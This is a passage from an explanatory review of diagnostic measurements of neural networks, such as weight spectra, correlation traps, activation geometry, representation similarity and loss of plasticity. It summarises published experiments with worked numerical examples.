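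The collapse is a valuable test because it breaks the link with training time. An indicator that merely rises throughout training can match the improvement but not the decline that follows. Several indicators failed in this way:

- The weight norm grew throughout the run.
- Activation sparsity, the share of units with activations below a threshold, generally kept rising, apart from a slight dip near the peak.
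- Absolute weight entropy, which describes how the sizes of the weights are distributed, showed no clear change at the collapse.
- Local circuit complexity, which measures how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights become zero, stayed fairly flat until some noise at the end.

Prakash and Martin's preferred signal is the correlation trap. To count the traps in a layer, they:

1. Shuffle all the entries of the weight matrix at random, which destroys the correlations between weights but keeps every individual value.
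2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, as for an ordinary weight spectrum.
3. Fit the Marchenko-Pastur curve, which describes purely random weights, to the bulk of these eigenvalues.
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie further above the curve's upper edge than random variation would explain.

A few extreme weights are enough to create a trap. Suppose a shuffled 200 × 200 matrix has entries with a standard deviation of 1, so the curve ends at an eigenvalue of 4. A single entry of 30 guarantees an eigenvalue of at least 30²/200 = 4.5. In the collapsed MNIST network, one first-layer weight had reached about −14.8 while most remained near zero. Some of the strongest patterns in that layer looked like particular digits, which suggests that it had memorized individual examples.

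The table lists the trap counts and alpha, the spectral exponent whose validity is disputed. The same paper reports both for a transformer trained on modular addition.

| Measurement | Before grokking | Near the peak | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average alpha | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, traps in first and second layers | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 7.5 and 1 |
| Modular addition, test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
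| Modular addition, average alpha | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition, average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Traps, which can be detected without training or test data, distinguished the collapsed networks from the others in both tasks. It is less certain how much warning they give, because one example shows a single large trap just before the collapse, but the average count rises at about the same time as test accuracy falls. The number of traps only roughly indicates how severe the collapse is. With weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy on MNIST declined only slightly, yet the network had two traps in the first layer and one in the second, the same counts as the badly collapsed network.

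Prakash and Martin have not shown that traps cause the collapse. Weight decay reduced both traps and collapse, but it also changes much else about training. Limiting only the extreme weights and checking whether test accuracy still collapses would be a more direct test. Traps can also fail the invariance test, because if a hidden ReLU unit depends mainly on one input, rescaling the unit by a large factor can create a trap without changing the network's function.

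### Opposite movements of alpha

On MNIST, alpha fell below 2, as its theory predicts. Values in this range are supposed to indicate overfitting. Prakash and Martin call this an early warning, but they also report that the fall below 2 came just after the large drop in test accuracy, so in that run it only confirmed the drop.

In the modular addition model, alpha rose from 2.0 to 3.9 during the collapse. The final value is well inside the supposedly healthy range of 2 to 6 and almost the same as before grokking, so alpha alone would not reveal the collapse or distinguish it from the earlier memorization. The individual layers contradict the rule even more clearly. Four of the eight had an alpha below 2 at the peak, when test accuracy was 97%, and none did after the collapse.

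Prakash and Martin reply that traps distort the power-law fit, and that the spectra in this model are unusual enough to make alpha unreliable. They propose a broader rule that an alpha away from 2, together with traps, indicates collapse. The distortion is plausible, but the broader rule depends almost entirely on the traps, because alpha was also far from 2 before grokking in both models and was 2.9 at the peak on MNIST.

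The problem matters for larger models because Prakash and Martin also report an unusual number of layers with an alpha below 2 in OpenAI's language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest these layers may harm performance in unpredictable ways, but they did not test this. In their own transformer, such layers appeared when the network was generalizing best.

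## Activation geometry and learned representations

Weight statistics such as alpha describe only the weights. Activations depend on both the weights and the input, so they can show which inputs produce similar responses and in how many ways the responses differ. Researchers run many inputs through a network and record one layer's activations in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Each row gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The layer's activation geometry is the shape of the cloud that these points form.

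### Counting the directions in use

The covariance matrix of the activations records how strongly each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvalues are the variances of the cloud along its main axes, or principal components. The participation ratio turns these eigenvalues into an effective number of directions:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

For the eigenvalues 5, 3, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 10²/(25 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 100/36, or about 2.8. Four equal eigenvalues would give 4, and a single nonzero eigenvalue would give 1.

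Effective rank is a similar count based on entropy. One divides each eigenvalue by the total, which here gives shares pᵢ of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and computes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which is about 3.2. Some researchers use the singular values of the activation table instead. If the activations have mean zero, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and the effective rank is about 3.8. Researchers call both versions RankMe, so two papers can report different ranks for the same activations.

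Rotating the cloud or enlarging it evenly doesn't alter either count, but rescaling a single unit changes both. If each eigenvalue in the example belongs to its own ReLU unit, rescaling the first unit by a factor of 10 raises its variance from 5 to 500 and lowers the participation ratio from 2.8 to 1.02, without changing the network's function. Both counts therefore fail the invariance test, as raw norms and alpha do.

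### Choosing a model without labels

Effective rank is useful in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabeled images, usually by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. The training loss is a poor guide to how useful the learned representation is, so developers normally test it by training a linear classifier on the network's outputs, which requires labels. One common failure is dimensional collapse, in which the outputs vary in only a few directions.

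*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing the model whose outputs have the highest effective rank. A linear classifier can only combine the directions it receives, so outputs with few directions limit how many classes it can separate. The paper shows that the best possible training accuracy rises with rank and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. It relies on experiments to extend this to test accuracy on other datasets, including one that found a correlation above 0.99 between the rank on ImageNet and the rank on another dataset.

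They tested the idea with 110 models from five self-supervised methods. In nine searches, they varied one hyperparameter and picked the value that gave the highest rank, computed from 25,600 unlabeled training images. They then compared each chosen model with the one they would have selected using labeled ImageNet validation images. With the classifier trained on the networks' final outputs, the models chosen by rank were an average of 0.3 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, and 1.3 points less accurate at worst. On other datasets, they were an average of 0.2 points less accurate, with differences ranging from a gain of 1.7 to a loss of 3.0.

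This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because it tests the decision the indicator is meant to support. But Garrido and colleagues say that rank should only be used to compare runs of the same method, since methods also differ in other ways that affect accuracy. They also describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Some of their full-rank models performed badly, and on a dataset of car photographs the best model from one method did not have the highest rank. High rank is not sufficient because representations can vary in every direction without containing any information about the image, as random noise does. Garrido and colleagues also deliberately varied settings that directly change the rank, which probably made the relationship easier to detect than it would be in an ordinary search.

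### Compression and transfer to new classes

In supervised classifiers, low-dimensional activations in the last layers have often accompanied high test accuracy, so a high rank is not always a good sign. Neural collapse is an extreme form of this low-dimensional compression. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) investigated whether compression that suits the training classes makes a network less useful for other classes.

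They treat the activations for each class as a separate cloud and measure how hard the clouds are to separate. Imagine projecting two clouds onto fewer and fewer random dimensions. The critical dimension, N, is the smallest number at which a flat boundary can still separate them at least half the time. It satisfies

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius relative to their centres, and Ψ, the "utility", is low when the network has compressed the clouds in ways that don't help to separate them. With P = 2, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11. Halving D halves N. Unlike the participation ratio, D gives more weight to the points that matter for drawing the boundary.

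A low D therefore makes the training classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suspected it also means the network depends on a small set of features, some of which may be shortcuts. For instance, a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them has features that are little help in telling other animals apart.

Chou and colleagues trained several convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network had over 99% training accuracy and 88–95% test accuracy. They then froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its activations to recognize the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100, and correlated the classifier's accuracy with measurements made on CIFAR-10 alone. The table gives the Pearson correlations from their conference poster.

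| Architecture and optimizer | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Participation ratio | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| VGG-19, SGD | −0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| MobileNet, SGD | −0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0, SGD | −0.53 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| DenseNet-121, SGD | −0.24 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| VGG-19, AdamW | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
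| MobileNet, AdamW | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0, AdamW | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| DenseNet-121, AdamW | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Effective dimension had a strong positive correlation with transfer in all ten cases. Test accuracy was often informative, but the sign of its correlation changed with the optimizer, so it could not be used to predict transfer without already knowing the sign. The participation ratio was about as reliable as effective dimension under SGD but much less reliable under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

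Within each row, the networks differ only in learning rate, weight decay and seed, so these settings could be confounders, as they were for sharpness. Comparing effective dimension with learning rate and weight decay would show how much information the activations add beyond those two settings.

Chou and colleagues recommend the indicator only for comparing trained networks with similar accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but generalize badly. For corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor and compression was no longer a reliable warning.

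### Older and newer ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues then applied the indicator to 20 architectures that have two sets of ImageNet weights in the PyTorch software library. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations for nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions, which gives 180 comparisons between older and newer weights.

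One set of weights was predicted to transfer better than another only if its effective dimension and utility were both clearly higher. These predictions were right in 73.02% of comparisons (92 of 126), while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37.22%.

Choosing weights by ImageNet accuracy was right in 67 of 180 comparisons, which is worse than a coin flip. This method always selected the newer weights, which transferred worse in most comparisons. Developers had trained the newer weights with different recipes to raise ImageNet accuracy, and the resulting features were often less useful elsewhere.

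A fairer baseline would be to always choose the older weights. This rule needs no measurements and would be right in about 63% of the 180 comparisons. On the 126 for which the geometry gave a prediction, it would be right in 67%, compared with 73% for the geometry. The difference comes from a single architecture, Wide ResNet, for which the geometry favoured the newer weights, and those won on eight of the nine datasets. Where the geometry gave no verdict, neither set had a clear advantage, which suggests that it was right to abstain. These are encouraging signs, but one architecture is not much evidence that the geometry does more than detect which weights are newer. (The poster also lists a fifteenth architecture with a prediction, which would lower the score to 71.9%.)

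Simpler measurements, including the participation ratio and a measure of neural collapse, did about as well, scoring between 62% and 76% alone or in pairs. The predictions were worst for the two largest vision transformers, with one of nine datasets right for one model and four of nine for the other. The choice between the two sets of weights also matters less if one retrains the whole network on the new task. In tests on flowers and cars, networks retrained from either set reached similar accuracy, though those starting from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

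### Expansion and contraction in language models

The classifiers were fully trained networks. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank during the training of the OLMo-2 and Pythia language models. They computed it from the final layer's activations at the last token of each text.

While the loss fell almost steadily, the rank changed in three phases. It dropped quickly as the learning rate warmed up, when the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold, before falling again as the variance became concentrated in fewer directions. The same pattern appeared in models of different sizes and at intermediate layers, although in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model the rank later rose and fell again.

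To connect the phases to behaviour, Li and colleagues measured how closely the Pythia models' predictions followed the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. This kind of memorization increased with the rank and peaked near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly during the later contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both phases.

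But the contraction may have nothing to do with factual knowledge. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, in which some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. The model separated the common classes first and later fitted the rare ones by reusing its dominant directions. When they made all classes equally common or removed the limit on dimensions, the contraction disappeared. With a squared-error loss, the rank only expanded. Unequal word frequencies and limited width may therefore be enough to produce the contraction in language models.

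During later training of Tülu 3.1, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the rank rose when developers fine-tuned the model on example answers, rose again when they trained it on preferences between answers, and fell during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. After reinforcement learning, the model was more likely than before to solve a maths contest problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of diversity that accompanied the fall in rank, but they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

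A falling rank went with better factual recall in one stage of training and with less varied solutions in another, so one cannot predict from the rank alone which will occur.

In another experiment by Li and colleagues, the ten directions with the most variance were almost irrelevant to the task, which raises a problem for any count based on variance. When they kept only those directions, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about chance. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9%.

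Such directions can dominate the participation ratio. If one eigenvalue is 100 and fifty others are 1, the participation ratio is 150²/(10,000 + 50), or about 2.2. If the large direction is irrelevant to the task, the network may still be using the other fifty. Effective rank is less distorted, at about 7, but still far too low. Li and colleagues cite their result as a reason to use the whole spectrum instead of a few top directions. This is sensible, but a statistic of the whole spectrum still weights each direction by its variance rather than its usefulness.

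### Memorized examples as features

Counting directions does not show what they represent. A toy experiment at the AI company Anthropic showed what they represent when a network overfits. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained a small network to compress an input with 10,000 features into two hidden units and then reconstruct it. Each feature was zero 99.9% of the time. Because so few features are active together, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

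With a small training set, the network stored the individual examples. Their activations formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, while the directions for individual features looked scattered. With a large training set, the network represented five of the features with their own directions, arranged in a pentagon, and largely did not represent the others. These directions are useful for new inputs because the same features occur in them.

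Henighan and colleagues tracked the change by measuring how much of a dimension each example takes up. For an example with activation vector h, this is the squared length of h divided by the sum, over all examples, of the squared projection of each example's activations onto the direction of h. If ten examples form a regular polygon in two dimensions, each takes up 2/10 = 0.2 of a dimension. As the training set grew, the share for each example shrank, and eventually the share for a few features rose.

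Between these two solutions, the test loss rose before it fell. This is an example of double descent, in which performance on new data worsens and then recovers as the amount of data or the size of the model increases. Here, the loss rose as the network stopped storing examples but before it had learned features. A statistic based on the assumption that more data always reduces overfitting would be wrong in this range.

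Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, though they began at different dataset sizes. Generalizing features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. In further tests, the switch to generalizing features depended on how often each feature occurred, and happened at about ten occurrences per feature. Changing the weight decay did not change when the switch happened, which counts against the idea that the network stops storing examples because the penalty on its weights becomes too great.

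Jermyn also found that both solutions can exist in the same network. When one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the network represented it with its own direction, alongside four general features. A single score for the whole network would average over both solutions.

This account of overfitting is more informative than a correlation with the generalization gap because it describes what the network learns in place of general features. It is also the hardest of these ideas to apply to real networks. Henighan and colleagues knew the true features because they had generated the data, and they describe their theory of overfitting as naive and probably too simple. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so plotting a direction isn't enough to tell whether it represents a feature or a remembered example.

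### Comparing two representations

Another approach measures how similar two sets of activations are, for example in two layers or two networks, without naming the features. Comparing unit by unit doesn't work, because the same information may be in different units. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied to neural networks, compares relationships between examples instead. For example, it measures whether images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

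The usual version is linear CKA. After subtracting each unit's average, let A and B be the two activation tables, with a row for each unit and a column for each example. Then

CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ × ‖BBᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The result is 1 if the two clouds of points have the same shape and 0 if the two sets of activations are uncorrelated. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) notes that it doesn't change if one reorders the units, rotates the activations or multiplies all of them by the same number.

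According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), CKA reliably matches each layer of a network with the same layer of another network that differs only in its random initialization, which several earlier measures could not do. This is partly why CKA became popular. However, it needs a lot of data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA values for image models became stable with about 10,000 images.

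High-variance directions dominate CKA, as they do the participation ratio. If the covariance of a layer's activations has eigenvalues 5, 3, 1 and 1, deleting the two smallest directions removes any information they carried, but the CKA with the original activations is still √(34/36), or 0.97, out of a maximum of 1.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same problem in BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to judge from the remaining activations whether a film review was positive. They counted a difference as large enough to notice when it exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. The table shows how much each measure missed before it passed this threshold. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any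 deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Projection-weighted CCA looks for pairs of directions, one in each set, that correlate strongly. It was the most sensitive to deletions, but it also reacted strongly to changes that hardly matter. By this measure, though not by CKA, the seventh layer of a BERT model was closer to every other layer of the same model than to the seventh layer of a BERT model with a different seed.

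Ding and colleagues therefore proposed judging a similarity measure by its rank correlation with differences in behaviour, such as probe accuracy or performance on unusual data. Procrustes distance, a much older measure than CKA, did consistently well. In one set of models, no measure predicted differences in performance on unusual data better than chance. *ReSi* (2024) uses a similar test based on models' predictions. It adds a second test, in which researchers build groups of models that should be similar within each group and different between groups.

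CKA can also exaggerate differences. Multiplying the first ReLU unit in the four-direction example by 10 and compensating in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged, but the CKA between the original and rescaled activations is 0.84. In a more extreme case, Theiss and colleagues' networks behave identically although their patterns of similarity are nearly uncorrelated. CKA alone therefore can't prove that two networks behave differently or that they contain the same information. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) adds that a high CKA between two consecutive layers does not mean that the later layer merely copies the earlier one.

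### Findings in random networks

A measurement can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of neural networks has a similar problem.

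The paper's demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights. Some principal components of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a probe could classify the reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe would still succeed, because different words produce different activations even in a random network, and words such as "awful" and "wonderful" are good clues to whether a review is positive. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but it is not evidence that the network has learned to recognize sentiment.

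*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the same analysis on B networks with random weights. If k of them give a result at least as good as the trained network's, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks, since the smallest possible value with 20 is 1/21.

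Comparing probes on trained and randomized networks changes the conclusions of some standard experiments. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing in every layer of trained BERT. But they weren't significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies in any layer, although their advantage rose in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. A non-significant result means that the probe's accuracy is not good evidence of learning, since a probe on a random network would do about as well. It doesn't show that the trained network lacks the information or learned nothing about it.

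Randomizing only some of a model's layers can give a more useful comparison than randomizing all of them. To test whether Pythia-160M had learned geography, researchers trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from the model's activations for their names. A probe on the trained word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. With these embeddings kept and all later layers randomized, a probe on the last layer still explained about 38%. The fully trained model did better, so its later layers had learned something about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

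Other controls include randomizing a single block, which tests whether that block matters; shuffling the labels, which tests whether the probe can fit anything; and using a partly trained checkpoint, which shows whether the result appeared early in training. Several of these don't require retraining the network, so they are practical even for large models. The controls would also suit geometric measurements, since networks that have learned nothing typically have a high effective dimension too.

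Even if an explanation beats a random network, other explanations may fit equally well. In the paper's example, two hidden units, A and B, both copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either unit is on. Disabling B leaves the output correct, which suggests that the network uses A. Disabling A instead gives equally good evidence for B. Switching on each unit separately while the input is "no" shows that the network uses both, because the output changes to "yes" each time and neither single-unit explanation predicts both changes.

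## Internal signs that a network will stop learning new tasks

A network can have well-understood activations and still be a poor starting point for further training. Plasticity is a trained network's ability to keep learning from new data or new tasks. Networks can lose it gradually, until they learn a new task worse than a freshly initialized network of the same design. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it learned earlier. If an internal measurement changed before learning got worse, engineers would know when to intervene.

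### Thousands of tasks in a row

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with a long series of small tasks. In each one, a convolutional network learned to tell apart a new pair of ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses. It made 250 passes through 1,200 training images per task and was then tested on 200 new ones. Later tasks are no harder than earlier ones, so falling accuracy means the network is getting worse at learning.

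On early tasks the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear classifier, and at some step sizes they did worse. In another experiment, an 18-layer ResNet received the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. Up to about 40 classes, it was more accurate than networks retrained from scratch, but by the time it had all 100 it was 5% less accurate.

Dohare and colleagues looked inside networks that learned up to 800 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels rearranged differently. As accuracy declined, the average weight grew and the effective rank of the activations fell. Up to 25% of the units also became inactive, outputting zero for every image in a sample of 2,000.

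### How each sign could slow learning

An inactive ReLU unit, like the one in the two-weight network with w₁ = −1, passes no gradient back, so its incoming weights stop changing. It can recover only if changes in earlier layers or in the data give it a positive input again.

Large weights are a problem because the Adam optimizer limits each update to roughly the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step can change a weight of 0.1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.01%. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) attributes this explanation to earlier work by Dohare and colleagues. It also describes a problem with small weights. When a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero, they change very slowly because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight.

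A low effective rank means the network has fewer directions to reuse on the next task. If 100 units always rise and fall together, the output layer can build only one pattern from them, which may be enough for the current task but not for the next one.

A measure of plasticity doesn't have to pass the invariance test, because networks that compute the same function can learn at very different speeds, as the two-weight network did at (1, 2) and (10, 0.2).

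### Keeping networks plastic

Dohare and colleagues also compared several training methods on the rearranged digits. One of them, Shrink and Perturb, shrinks all the weights slightly and adds random noise to them. Continual backpropagation, their own method, resets a few of the least useful units during training. It measures a unit's usefulness as its typical activation multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.

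| Method | Plasticity | Weights | Inactive units | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Declines | Grow | Increase | Falls |
| Dropout | Declines more | As in ordinary training | As in ordinary training | As in ordinary training |
| Penalty on weight size | Declines less | Stop growing | Increase | Lowest of the five |
| Shrink and Perturb | Almost fully preserved | Stop growing | Fewer than in ordinary training | Below ordinary training |
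| Continual backpropagation | Preserved | Stop growing | Almost none | Stays high |

Effective rank doesn't always match how well these methods preserve plasticity. The weight penalty and Shrink and Perturb both led to a lower rank than ordinary training but preserved more plasticity. Weight size is a better indicator, but none of the three signs explains why dropout made the loss of plasticity worse.

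On the 5,000th pair of ImageNet classes, a network trained with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy in about 10 passes, compared with about 125 for a fully reset network. But continual backpropagation improved all three signs at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The methods also ran from the start of training, so the results show that engineers can prevent a loss of plasticity, but not whether they can reverse one.

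### Correlations that change direction

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether such signs work consistently. They trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on simple tasks built from MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Every 5,000 steps, they copied each agent's network, trained the copy for 2,000 steps to fit random targets, and recorded the remaining loss. This loss measures plasticity directly, so they could compare it with the network's internal statistics.

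In one study, the correlation between plasticity and each of four statistics changed direction across settings. Larger weights went with a greater loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 images but a slightly smaller loss on MNIST. The correlation for the rank of the weight matrices also reversed between the two sets of images, while those for the rank of the activations and the number of inactive units reversed when the reward rules changed. Most of the correlations were weak. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) likewise found that small updates, inactive units, low rank and growing weights each failed to explain the loss in some settings.

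Lyle and colleagues argued that a quantity whose correlation reverses can't be a cause. That is too strong, as their own later work shows.

### Several causes

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, identified separate ways in which a network can lose plasticity:

- A sudden change of task can shift the inputs of many units to one side of zero. ReLU units with only negative inputs become inactive. Those with only positive inputs become linear, so they still pass gradients but reduce the range of functions the network can express. A count of inactive units misses them.
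- Growing weights can make the loss sharper and saturate components such as attention heads.
- If a network has to predict numbers far from zero, it can devote one dominant direction of its activations to their average. That direction then dwarfs the ones it needs to tell inputs apart. The larger the average, the worse the network later learned new targets.

The 2024 paper also explains how weight growth can cause a loss of plasticity without consistently correlating with it. When most of a network's units are inactive, little gradient reaches the weights and they stop growing, so the least plastic network may not have the largest weights. Weight decay can reverse the relationship. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that inactive units receive no gradient to oppose the decay, so their weights shrink, and a small average weight can then mean that much of the network is inactive.

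Plasticity loss has several causes, so a single indicator may not detect every case. Suppose half of network A's units have become inactive, network B's weights have grown tenfold, and network C was trained to predict numbers near 1,000. All three learn a new task slowly, but the count of inactive units identifies only A, and the weight norm identifies only B. A test of convergent validity would count this disagreement against both indicators, even though each correctly detects one cause.

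Treating several causes together worked better than treating one. In the 2024 classification experiments, the best combination was a weight penalty with layer normalization, which standardizes a layer's values for each example. With both, accuracy tended to rise over 20 successive tasks. But in reinforcement learning, the weight penalty interfered with learning, and layer normalization alone gave modest improvements.

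### Forecasting progress on a new task

These causes differ but might leave a common trace, which the 2024 paper suggests looking for in the empirical neural tangent kernel. This is a table that compares, for each pair of inputs, how the two would change the weights. In the networks that had lost plasticity, much of the table reduced to a few repeated patterns, which suggests that the networks could no longer adjust their outputs for different inputs independently.

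Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a high rank of the activations or of this kernel doesn't guarantee further learning. They construct a network whose activations on 100 inputs have an effective rank of 98, but the new task depends entirely on a direction missing from them. The gradient is exactly zero, so the network never improves on that task, while a sufficiently wide random network would remove nearly all the loss in one step. No statistic that ignores the new task's correct answers could detect the problem, because the same network could learn other tasks from the same inputs.

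Their alternative, optimization readiness, uses the gradient on the new task. With L for the loss, ‖g‖ for the gradient norm and V for the variance of the gradient between batches,

readiness = (‖g‖²/L) × ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + V).

The first factor is high when the gradient is strong compared with the remaining loss, and the second is high when the gradient is reliable. If ‖g‖² = 4, L = 2 and V = 12, readiness is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

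Wang and colleagues saved copies of networks as they trained on long sequences of tasks, then measured by what fraction each copy's loss fell in 100 training steps on a new task. The table shows how often each indicator ranked a pair of saved networks correctly. The regression task used a network with only two hidden layers of five units.

| Indicator | Slowly changing regression | Rearranged MNIST |
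|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of activations | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Rank of the tangent kernel | 77.9% | Not measured |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

On MNIST, the share of active units did worse than guessing, possibly in part because the scoring counts ties as errors. Effective rank did almost as well as readiness there. But rank and plasticity both tend to fall during long training, and the comparison doesn't include the number of tasks already learned, which might have ranked the networks well by itself.

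Readiness is the best of these predictors, but it needs labelled data from the new task, so it can't predict whether a network will struggle with tasks nobody has specified yet. Anyone who has those data could instead train a copy of the network for 100 steps and measure the improvement. Measuring readiness takes less computation than that, and for the regression task it still worked with only ten examples.

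### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Developers of language models normally pretrain a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it, for example to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make the final model worse. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction tuning it scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

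One proposed internal sign is sensitivity to noise in the weights. Researchers added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text, a form of average-case sharpness. In models of 15 to 90 million parameters, sensitivity rose steadily with the amount of pretraining.

In a simplified linear model with noisy weights, learning more features can eventually raise the loss. The model learns features from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise in the weights then adds about 2dγ²σ, where d is the width and γ is the size of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added loss is 0.5σ. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 then lowers the noisy model's loss by 0.24, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06.

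The OLMo-1B versions came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling rate is the main cause. This fits the edge of stability, where a smaller step size permits greater sharpness. They examined two models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, whose developers kept the learning rate constant until late in pretraining. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose rapidly when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point.

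Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate also can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found more sensitivity after longer pretraining. Rofin and colleagues also describe sharper models as more plastic, because they pick up new features and lose old ones more easily. High sensitivity is therefore better interpreted as a sign that a model will forget than that it can no longer learn.

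Interventions support that interpretation. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) lowered sharpness with sharpness-aware minimization, higher peak learning rates and a shorter period of learning rate decay. All three improved the trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old abilities, so a side effect of one method is unlikely to explain the result. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a short phase of sharpness-aware training after the main pretraining was enough to reduce forgetting. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends omitting the decay altogether.

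### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested more directly how well networks learn new material. They trained transformers with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each rotation, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and recorded how quickly its loss fell.

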